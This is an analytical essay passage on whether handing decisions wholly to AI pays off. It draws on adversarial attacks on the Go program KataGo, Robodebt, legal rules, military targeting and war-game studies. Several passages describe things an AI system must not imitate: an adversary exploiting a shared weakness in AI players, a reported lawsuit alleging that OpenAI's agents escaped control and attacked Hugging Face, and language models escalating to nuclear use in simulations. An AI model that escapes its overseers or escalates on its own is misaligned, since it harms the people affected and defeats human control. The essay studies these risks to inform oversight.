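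Using several different models makes it harder to reuse an attack, but it gives less protection against an opponent who understands why the attack works. The adversary that beat KataGo 97 percent of the time won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against. However, the human expert who had learned the trick beat Leela Zero too, and other players used it against several more programs. The models shared a weakness that a flexible opponent could find, probably because they had all learned by playing against themselves.

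Automatic monitoring can catch attacks that the decision-making AI misses, as long as it uses independent evidence. KataGo's confidence would have been useless as an alarm because it stayed near 99 percent while the program was playing into the trap. A record of repeated losses to the same weak opponent would have worked much better. The Oslo exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms from December 2007 onwards, but the exchange didn't assign an investigator until February, and its head of surveillance first halted trading in one of the shares on March 14. An automatic loss limit at Timber Hill could have stopped its trading program much earlier, without human intervention.

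### What a person adds

Human approvers are predictable too. Hauliers who know that the second broker's manager sees only contracts above €10,000 can split an €18,000 job into two smaller contracts to avoid her review. If she approves nearly everything on Friday afternoons, they will learn to send their worst terms then. AI may also get better at finding such habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that, in a small version of the game, learns to win more money from weak opponents while still playing close to the unexploitable strategy. An actor that delegates every decision to AI could use similar methods against its rivals' managers, so exploitation could increase its advantage as well as reduce it.

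A human approver helps mainly because she makes different mistakes from the AI. Tseng and colleagues note that humans can easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo. Even a weak player watching the game could have warned KataGo about the ring, although she would have ruined its play if she had overruled every move she didn't understand. A second AI trained differently might also catch the AI's mistakes, but the attack's success against so many Go programs suggests it is hard to know in advance whether two AIs have different weaknesses.

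A person can provide most of this benefit against repeated attacks without approving anything. Suppose an exploit costs the first broker €3,000 a day and automatic monitoring stops nine in ten exploits after one day. The rest continue until the owners review the results. With quarterly reviews, these remaining exploits run for 45 days on average, and the expected loss per exploit is 0.9 × €3,000 + 0.1 × 45 × €3,000, or €16,200. With weekly reviews, they run for 3.5 days on average, and the expected loss falls to €3,750. Contracts don't wait for the review, so the broker keeps its full speed advantage. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the problem, which should be easier from a week of losses than from a single contract.

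Reviewing decisions afterwards doesn't help against an exploit that a rival uses only once. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had studied it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used its weakness before they found it in 2022. A rival could find such a flaw by testing a copy of the AI, then save it for the largest contract of the year or the first day of a war. Monitoring would have no earlier losses to detect, and retraining would come too late. Human approval of the few irreversible decisions may therefore be worth the delay, if the person can recognise a trap that the AI can't.

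## Does full delegation cost an actor its legitimacy?

Most decisions take effect only because other people go along with them. Legitimacy here means the willingness of citizens, customers, staff, courts and allies to accept an actor's decisions without being forced. An actor that removes people from its decisions may lose some legitimacy, even if the AI decides well.

Losing legitimacy can cost an actor money. A drug maker might move its shipments from the first freight broker to the second because it wants to talk to somebody responsible when a load goes missing. Hauliers might sue the first broker, its staff might leave, and a regulator might order it to restore human approval.

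Insurance may also cost more, though probably for both brokers. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, using standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk. The exclusion applies whether or not a person approved what the AI did.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. A computer program took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

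Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The program would spread her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each, and calculate a debt for the 13 fortnights in which she had earned nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt, usually with old payslips.

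The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney's (2026) *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion, but much of that is money the government should never have claimed. A royal commission estimated the net loss at A$565 million (A$971 million in costs minus A$406 million in savings), according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The government had planned to save A$4.7 billion, AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports. A later settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million including legal and administrative costs, brings the net loss to about A$1.1 billion.

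Robodebt's income averaging and its demand that people disprove their debts would have been just as unlawful if staff had done the calculations. Carney cites the researcher Paul Henman's view that the scheme was "not a techno-failure". But automation greatly increased the number of people it harmed. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains that the department removed staff so that it could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year. At the old pace, the scheme would have reached perhaps a fiftieth as many people.

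Removing staff also removed a check. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes the compliance officers whose job had been to investigate discrepancies and contact the people concerned. An officer who rang the woman in the example would probably have found the mistake. However, at least one frontline employee, Colleen Taylor, raised her concerns with the head of her department, and the scheme continued. Human approval would have helped much more if staff had also had the power to stop using the averaging rule.

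### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials reviewed cases, but the harm was still enormous. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded a whole year's childcare allowance back because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution.

From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that officials examined the riskiest applications by hand but had no information about why the system had flagged them. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law, which began years before the model and which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Automation therefore explains less of the harm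 here than in Australia.

The Dutch government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims and budgeted well over €5 billion to compensate them. The government in office resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later and he kept his job. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when Robodebt began, won a national election in May 2019 while the scheme was still running. In both countries, the failures harmed victims and taxpayers far more than the politicians in charge.

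### What the law requires of people

Company law requires little human involvement. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one director to be. Directors don't have to approve individual contracts, so a broker whose human board reads a quarterly summary could delegate nearly all its decisions to AI.

European law is stricter about decisions that affect individuals. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has barred fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless the person consents, a contract makes them necessary or a specific law allows them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee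 approve whatever the score implies.

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide on welfare, jobs or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for these duties. The postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves it to no later than December 2, 2027 for the uses above, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

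Even then, the Act will mostly require a person to oversee the AI and be able to intervene, rather than to approve each action. It also exempts military and national security systems. A European freight broker could probably let AI sign most of its contracts without violating the Act.

An owner stays liable for what its AI does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

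California is pursuing the same principle on a much larger scale in a lawsuit that its Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

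No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The possible cost is hard to estimate because California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. The maximum penalty would be $200,000 for eighty incidents but $2.5 billion for a million misled customers. An injunction could cost more than either if it stopped work on OpenAI's most capable models.

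The complaint is mainly about monitoring and containment, and a company could improve both without having people approve every action. A win for California would therefore make careless delegation more expensive, but wouldn't necessarily make full delegation unlawful.

### Do people accept AI decisions less?

In experiments, people usually consider a decision less legitimate if an AI made it, but the size of the difference varies. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans about hypothetical court cases. Participants saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, mainly because they expected humans to be more accurate and thorough. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand.

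Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) used a survey to test whether good outcomes and a right of appeal make companies' algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Participants saw decisions with good outcomes as more legitimate, and a right of appeal partly offset the loss of legitimacy from a bad outcome. Notices and impact assessments had little effect. Neither a good outcome nor a right of appeal was enough to make a decision seem legitimate if it was based on something arbitrary or offensive, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

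An appeal happens after the decision, so an actor can offer appeals and keep most of its speed. Suppose the first broker's AI rejects 2,000 hauliers' claims a month and 3 percent of the hauliers appeal. If a person spends half an hour on each appeal, the appeals take 30 hours a month, and the other 1,940 decisions need no human review. But the person must be able to change the result. The New Daily (2026) complains that in some newer Australian welfare assessments, a reviewer can only order the system to decide again.

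These experiments are several years old and used imaginary cases, so they can't show who would sue or take their business elsewhere. Driverless taxis offer some evidence of real behaviour. Waymo and Cruise removed the human driver in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state believed Cruise had misrepresented the accident. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding and by spring 2025 provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

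Customers evidently accept a car with no driver if it seems safe. The lack of a driver can't by itself explain why Cruise failed, since Waymo's cars had none either, but it meant Cruise depended almost entirely on public and official trust in its software.

### The moral crumple zone

A restrained actor may keep a human approver mainly to protect its reputation. In a related study of government decisions, Waldman and Martin found that having a human in the loop made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when serious errors were likely. An actor could therefore gain legitimacy from an approver who catches almost no errors.

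The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers, even though that person had little control over what happened.

After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the job of staying alert while a computer did nearly all the driving.

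Such a person barely slows an actor down. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. Cigna disputed the account, but patients sued, and California later passed a law that requires a qualified health professional to decide when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The doctors' signatures gave Cigna some protection from criticism until the records of how long they spent on each request became public.

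Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why sham approval is tempting. Having AI make one more decision costs almost nothing, while examining a disputed one still takes a person's attention. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". Many actors could therefore keep a human approver for the sake of legitimacy while doing little to limit what their AI decides.

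### Who pays, and when?

Full delegation damages legitimacy most for actors whose decisions affect identifiable people who can sue, vote or leave, such as welfare agencies, health insurers and taxi companies. An AI company that uses agents to write code risks less, because customers rarely know or care whether a person approved each change. Secrecy also protects legitimacy, at least until someone outside the organization is harmed. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

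An authoritarian state may also lose little legitimacy by handing its decisions to AI. Its courts can't easily stop it, and its citizens may not object. In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80 percent approved of social credit systems, which reward and punish behaviour. Some respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly, and many of these systems involved little automated decision-making. Such a state still needs foreign customers and competent officials, but it can ignore a lot of public anger that would force a minister to resign elsewhere.

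The consequences for the actor also tend to come late. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years. Some victims will wait until at least mid-2028 for individually assessed compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

A delay this long can make dropping approval profitable even if the eventual settlement exceeds the original gains. Suppose the first broker earns an extra €1 million a year for four years by dropping approval, then pays a settlement at the end of the tenth year. If it reinvests the gains at 5 percent a year, it can pay about €5.8 million without losing money overall. At 15 percent, it can pay about €11.5 million. A distant lawsuit is therefore a weaker deterrent to an actor that can quickly turn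 an early advantage into growth.

A regulator that can suspend operations is a much stronger restraint. Cruise lost its permits within three weeks, long before its taxis had earned back what General Motors spent on them. Loss of legitimacy is therefore most likely to stop full delegation in licensed industries, where one official decision can halt the business. It will probably do much less to restrain software firms, AI developers and secretive states, which can use their gains for years before anyone penalizes them.

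## Do faster machine decisions win battles?

Many military writers see war as the strongest case for removing human approval, because an army that takes too long to decide may lose a battle, which is a worse outcome than a slow freight broker losing a contract.

Their argument usually starts from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist in the 1970s. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle, known as the OODA loop, in which each side observes the situation, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Every action changes the situation the other side faces. A side with a shorter cycle can act again before its opponent has responded to its last action, so the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that no longer exists.

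Suppose an artillery battery moves every ten minutes, and its enemy needs fifteen minutes to spot it, choose a weapon and fire, so the shells always land on empty ground. If the enemy cuts its cycle to five minutes, it can hit the battery. Cutting the cycle again, to five seconds, helps much less. Speed also helps little if the enemy mistakes a decoy for the battery. Boyd himself considered orientation, or making sense of what has been observed, the most important step in the cycle.

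According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, AI can shorten observation and orientation to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent that also lets AI decide could be orders of magnitude faster. How much that speed matters depends on how quickly the situation changes.

### When does approval take too long?

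Suppose an opportunity lasts for an average time T and is equally likely to vanish at any moment. The chance that it still exists after a delay t is e^(−t/T). If human approval adds h to the delay, the edge from dropping it, measured in actions that come in time, is:

e^(h/T)

The table applies this to an approval that takes two minutes. The lifetimes are rough illustrations.

| Decision | How long the opportunity lasts | Edge from dropping approval |
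|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a mortar shell | 10 seconds | Over 100,000 |
| Steering a drone whose radio link is failing | 20 seconds | About 400 |
| Striking a mobile missile launcher | 10 minutes | 1.22 |
| Disconnecting a hacked computer | 30 minutes | 1.07 |
| Choosing a plan for a campaign | 2 weeks | 1.00 |
| Striking a building | 1 year | 1.00 |

The huge figure for mortar shells means that people cannot approve each shot, and armed forces accepted this long ago. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Hardly any modern force requires human approval for such shots, so dropping that requirement gives an advantage over few rivals.

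Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum five-second human review of lethal decisions, but would exempt defences of this kind and let commanders waive the review when necessary. For a target that lasts ten minutes, a five-second wait would lose less than 1 percent of opportunities, though a person could probably check very little in that time.

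Cyber defence is moving towards the fast end of the table. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Suppose AI writes a fix immediately, but a person takes four hours to approve it. If attacks arrive at random, the chance of one during those four hours is 0.6 percent when the average is a month, 15 percent when it is a day and 98 percent when it is an hour.

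Many flaws never attract an attack, so these figures overstate the danger from a typical one. Hasty fixes can also do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army that installed every AI-written fix everywhere at once could crash its own network in the same way, though it could reduce that risk without human approval by testing each fix on a few machines first.

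### Simulations and flight tests

The most direct evidence that requiring human approval can lead to defeat in battle comes from simulations that the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, presented in October 2020. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* describes units of a few hundred soldiers fighting with the help of AI-controlled drones and ground robots. Soldiers could review pictures of a target before the robots fired. Their frequent interruptions slowed their units so much that those units lost to ones with less human involvement. An expert on the programme said that slowing AI to human speed would lead to defeat.

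This gain did come from reducing human involvement. But Breaking Defense, which reported the results first, described the simulated world as radically simplified and noted that AI couldn't yet do the same in reality. Such a world leaves out many causes of mistakes, such as camouflage and civilians. The simulations therefore measured the drawbacks of approval without much of its benefit. They also tested frequent interruptions, so we can infer little from them about a single approval at the start of a mission.

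Two months earlier, DARPA had held its AlphaDogfight trials, in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The AI had perfect information about its opponent's position and took head-on shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision. In a September 2023 flight test, an AI flew a modified F-16 against one flown by a human pilot, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over. In 2025, an AI from the German company Helsing flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in practice combat at long range.

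These tests show that AI can fly a fighter well, but they compare AI with human pilots. An air force could use the same AI and still have a person authorise each attack. No trial has yet measured how many more fights the AI would win without that authorisation.

### Self-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots steer many of their small attack drones into targets by video. Russian jamming often breaks the radio link during the final approach, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes software that can recognise a target and steer the drone the rest of the way by itself.

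Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports a CSIS estimate, published in March 2025, that such software raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

The Kyiv Independent explains that the pilot still chooses the target and locks the drone onto it, so almost all of this gain comes from better guidance. An actor that keeps human approval gets the whole improvement, because the pilot decides before the link fails and adds no delay when a delay would ruin the strike.

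The size of the gain is uncertain. Drone maker Yaroslav Azhnyuk gave Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20 to 80 percent, but it was a preliminary result from one brigade using his product. A front-line pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Units may also save the better drones for easier targets, which would inflate the apparent gain.

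Early results came from a small share of Ukraine's drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5 percent had AI guidance and that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have it. If AI guidance made half of a fleet's drones hit their targets four times as often, the fleet would score 2.5 times as many hits.

The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar said in March 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had deployed fully autonomous weapons, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets.

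If drones chose their own targets, they could also attack where jamming prevents a pilot from seeing the target, and a force could fly more drones than it has pilots. Azhnyuk thinks full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100". That would require a hundred times as many drones in the air. If a brigade receives 500 drones a day and its pilots can already fly all 500, removing the pilots adds no attacks.

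Finding targets is also harder than following them. Another Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. Suppose pilots find ten vehicles, and drones that then guide themselves to those vehicles hit eight. Drones that search without a pilot would find fewer than five and, with the same guidance, hit fewer than four. Searching without pilots could still be worthwhile if drones are plentiful and trained pilots are scarce.

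### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence is one of the tasks where automation helps most, but automated systems have also killed friendly aircrew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

On March 23, a Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working, and the crew, with about a minute to decide, approved the shot. On April 2, the computer mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led work on the Pentagon's first autonomous weapons policy, the crew meant only to ready their launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

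Human approval failed in the first case, the Tornado shot. The approvers had little information beyond what the computer showed them, so their decision wasn't an independent check. In the second case, there was no human approval.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been too automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. One mistaken attack per 10,000 sorties would have meant shooting at about four friendly aircraft. An automatic mode that is sensible against a hundred missiles can be reckless when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, so when to switch it on matters as much as its accuracy.

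### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel used AI-assisted targeting on a much larger scale in the war they began against Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to strike it. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month.

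Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators still reviewed targets, but in an "exceedingly small" window of time, so the campaign wasn't a case of full delegation. Careful review need not have slowed it much. Reviewing 13,000 targets for half an hour each would take 6,500 hours, or 27 people working eight-hour shifts for a month. The first day's targets would take 500 hours, but staff can check buildings and bases before a war begins.

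On the first morning, a strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base but had stopped being part of the base more than a decade earlier.

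Investigators have found serious failures in how targets were checked. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story from March carried by the Oman Observer, described a preliminary military inquiry that pointed to old targeting data. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the war, but that the people who prepared targets didn't know.

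In September, a UN fact-finding mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case for war crimes. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible, and by November 26 the Pentagon hadn't released its findings.

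AI's role in the mistake is still disputed. Officials in the preliminary inquiry examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. O'Connor mentions media reports that list overreliance on AI among the causes. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". The public evidence so far fits his explanation well, since an outdated record can mislead people whether or not they use AI.

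AI could still have contributed by passing on the bad record faster than people could check it. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the error. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had only one person working on preventing civilian casualties when the war began.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which copies existing military procedures can make the same errors faster. He thinks the greatest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. A force that carries out 13,000 strikes a month would carry out about 3,000 in the week it might take to discover that a database is out of date.

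The high pace of strikes didn't end the war. In July, the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". In November, Iran was still attacking US forces, and few crews dared to take oil tankers through the Strait of Hormuz. Speed probably mattered most at the start, when the attackers killed Iran's supreme leader and could hit forces before they dispersed. A slower campaign would have exhausted the same list within months and faced the same problem. No slower campaign exists for comparison, but dropping the remaining human approvals would hardly have helped once good targets ran out.

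### Could automated forces escalate by accident?

Suppose two automated forces each answer an attack with one that is 20 percent larger. After ten exchanges the attacks are six times as large as the first, and after twenty, 38 times. Leaders have almost three weeks to stop the fighting if each exchange takes a day, but only twenty minutes if each takes a minute. The attacks grow because each reply is larger than the attack before it. If replies were 20 percent smaller, the fighting would die down at any speed. But speed takes away the time a person would need to notice a bad rule and change it.

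Human approval helps if people are more willing than the machine to stop. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it. He said he called it off ten minutes before the attack because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The episode also suggests that automation can calm a crisis, because leaders face less pressure to avenge a machine than a crew.

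Automated forces may also escalate because they misjudge their own results. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that an AI system may assess an attack using the same data that guided it. A wrong assumption can then seem confirmed, and the next attack builds on it.

In a 2020 war game run by the research organisation RAND, human players commanded partly automated forces, and the speed of the machines led to escalation the players hadn't intended. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons.

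In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. One model that was usually restrained became far more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

Such games are a poor guide to how often real systems would go to war. The models choose from actions the researchers offer them, their choices harm no one, and they may be imitating the crisis fiction and strategy books in their training data. Small changes to the scenario can also change the results a lot, as Max Lamparth and colleagues found when they compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' in many respects but could be more aggressive.

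None of these studies compares AI acting alone with AI whose proposals need a leader's approval, so they can't show how many of the escalations a person would have prevented. A leader who sees only the AI's assessment of a crisis may approve a bad recommendation, as the Patriot crew did.

### Will armies that keep approval lose?

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approval won't last in intense warfare because sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions than people can make. They expect commanders to bundle many decisions into one, accept whatever the AI recommends or change the system's settings without permission, which would leave them in control of the fighting in name only. War on the Rocks (2025) published a similar call for the United States to use large numbers of AI agents to make decisions faster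 than its competitors.

Hill and Gerras cite an Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, an AI system that suggested people to bomb in Gaza. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The Cipher Brief calls this the worst of both options, since approval causes delay without making anyone safer. But at 20 seconds each, fifty approvals a day take only about 17 minutes, so an army with such weak approvals already has most of the speed gain from full delegation and most of the risk.

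Their argument shows that people can't carefully approve every decision when too many arrive at once, but not that the AI would decide well without them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them. But he thinks they will fail in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

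Ramos describes leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues from this that AI should flag contradictions while a person still makes the decision. The incident also shows that human judgment can fail when every source points to the same wrong answer.

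Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes moving human judgment to an earlier stage. He doubts that a tired operator under fire would do better in a situation too unfamiliar for a well-trained model. He wants people to decide in advance how much risk to civilians is acceptable, then watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than overrule individual shots. This works best if the designers have foreseen the important situations and the people watching can stop the system before it repeats an error many times.

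Other sceptics doubt that slow decisions are armies' main problem. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that decades of automating for speed have made the United States less resilient. Faster decisions also can't make up for a shortage of weapons. In the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, US forces reportedly used about a quarter of their THAAD interceptors, which take years to replace.

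The two sides disagree partly because they are picturing different wars. If thousands of cheap drones fight over open water, with plenty of replacements and few civilians nearby, a force that requires human approval for each shot could lose quickly. In a long campaign against buildings and dispersed forces, approval takes a tiny part of the time, and choosing better targets could matter more than choosing them faster.

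DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its drone programmes together under a new command, which it aims to have operating by October 1, 2027. A single command could buy drones and train crews faster even if people still approved every attack.

Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, reports that he expects competition for speed to push people out of many combat decisions, but over decades. American policy already leaves room for that. Santoro points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each use.

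## Did early adopters of past military technologies gain decisive advantage?

In the 1970s, Soviet military writers began to argue that warfare was entering a period of major change. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment took up the idea. In 1992 it issued Andrew Krepinevich's study *The Military-Technical Revolution* (reissued in 2002), which examined what the idea meant for the United States.

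*Cavalry to Computer* (1994), Krepinevich's essay for The National Interest, describes four elements of a military revolution: new technology, the weapons and other systems that use it, new ways of fighting, and forces reorganised to fight that way. All four are necessary. Together they make armed forces far more effective, often by a factor of ten or more. Krepinevich counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. The change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about fifty years, and the nuclear revolution about fifteen.

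A rival that keeps human approval already has similar AI, so full delegation would change only how forces fight and are organised. The most relevant cases are therefore the ones where both sides had much the same equipment but only one had reorganised around it. In the table, these are Prussia, Germany and Japan. The lead times are approximate because they depend on which events mark the start and end.

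| Early adopter | Lead over main rivals | What the lead won | How rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia: railways, rapid-fire rifles and a general staff, 1866 | Months for the rifle, several years for the staff | Leadership of northern Germany | France adopted a better rifle, then rebuilt its army after 1871 |
| Britain: HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | About 3 years | No war or major concession | Germany built similar ships |
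| Germany: armoured warfare, 1939–41 | About 3 years | Most of continental Europe, until 1944–45 | The Allies reorganised and outproduced it |
| Japan: massed aircraft carriers, 1941 | About 6 months | South-East Asia and the western Pacific, until 1945 | The United States built far more carriers |
| United States: nuclear weapons, 1945 | 4 years | Helped to end the war with Japan | The Soviet Union built its own bomb |
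| United States: stealth and guided weapons, 1991 | Well over a decade | The liberation of Kuwait | Insurgency, long-range missiles and, later, similar weapons |

### Similar equipment, different organisation

Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. In its 1866 war with Austria, Prussia brought its armies to the front on five railway lines, while Austria relied mainly on one. Prussian soldiers could also fire their breech-loading rifles several times as fast as the Austrians could fire theirs, and could reload lying down. Prussia won in seven weeks.

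Within months, France adopted a rifle with about twice the range of Prussia's. It still lost to Prussia and its German allies in 1870–71, partly because its enemies mobilised faster and had better artillery. Prussia also had a general staff, a permanent body of officers trained to plan campaigns, which took much longer to copy than a rifle. Prussia's lead still had limits. Bismarck, its chief minister, gave Austria mild terms in 1866 partly because he feared French intervention.

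Germany's victory over France in 1940 was more complete. France and its allies had more tanks, and many French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. But Germany concentrated its tanks in ten divisions that had their own infantry and artillery, put radios in the tanks and supported them from the air. France signed an armistice after six weeks.

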